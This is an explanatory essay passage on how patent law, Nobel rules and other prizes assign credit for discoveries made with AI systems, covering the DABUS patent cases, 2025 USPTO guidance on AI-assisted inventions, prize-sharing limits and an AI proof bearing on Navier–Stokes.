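Patent law is clearer than journal policy about who can be credited. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. Courts in several other countries also ruled against Thaler. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not check applications against most of the legal requirements.

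In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions, replacing its 2024 guidance. The office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases. A person is the inventor if they conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This rule follows the instrument view and excludes both AI systems and people who only supplied data or tools.

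The rule is easy to apply when a chemist designs a molecule and uses AI to predict whether it will dissolve. It is much harder to apply when a scientist asks an agent for a protein that sticks to a chosen target, and the agent returns a sequence nobody had thought of. The agent cannot be the inventor, and the scientist may have trouble showing that she conceived the protein, because she had only a goal when she wrote the prompt. If nobody conceived it, there may be no valid patent. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* warns that companies might then invest less in such inventions or keep them secret.

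This gives companies a reason to say in a press release that the AI system worked autonomously, and in a patent application for the same work that a scientist had the idea. A rival could quote the press release to challenge the patent.

### Three Nobel laureates at most

The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize and let each awarding body decide whether organisations can win. Only the Peace Prize has gone to organisations. The science prizes therefore reflect what Clark and Khosrowi call an agent-centred account, in which a few people make the discovery and everyone else helps.

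The limit affects large projects most, and AlphaFold is far from the largest. The 2016 paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves had around 1,000 authors, and three of the project's leaders shared the 2017 physics prize. The 2013 physics prize went to two theorists for predicting the Higgs boson, although the citation also mentioned the ATLAS and CMS experiments.

A prize committee that can pick only three people will tend to pick leaders, because leadership is the easiest reason to defend for choosing them over hundreds of colleagues. In AI research, this would favour the heads of companies and laboratories over the engineers who built the system and the people who supplied its data.

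A prize can also be shared among a large team. In 2016 a special Breakthrough Prize for gravitational waves gave $1 million to the project's three founders and divided $2 million among 1,012 other contributors. Those contributors could all say they had won the prize, though each received slightly less than $2,000, too little to change a career.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow it to include someone in an award if the solution depends crucially on their earlier work. This could matter for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's proof builds on the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the institute said in September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would assess the result and assign credit without hurrying. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, but the institute could still decide whom to recognise.

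If an AI system makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, *Credit Where Credit Is Due* recommends naming people as the authors and describing the system's part in the paper that reports the discovery. It compares this to giving a prize to the scientists who built a telescope rather than to the telescope. The comparison is a stronger argument for rewarding the system's developers than for rewarding the person who typed the prompt. It also has an uncomfortable precedent. The 1974 physics prize rewarded the designer of the telescope used to discover pulsars but left out Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who first noticed the signal.
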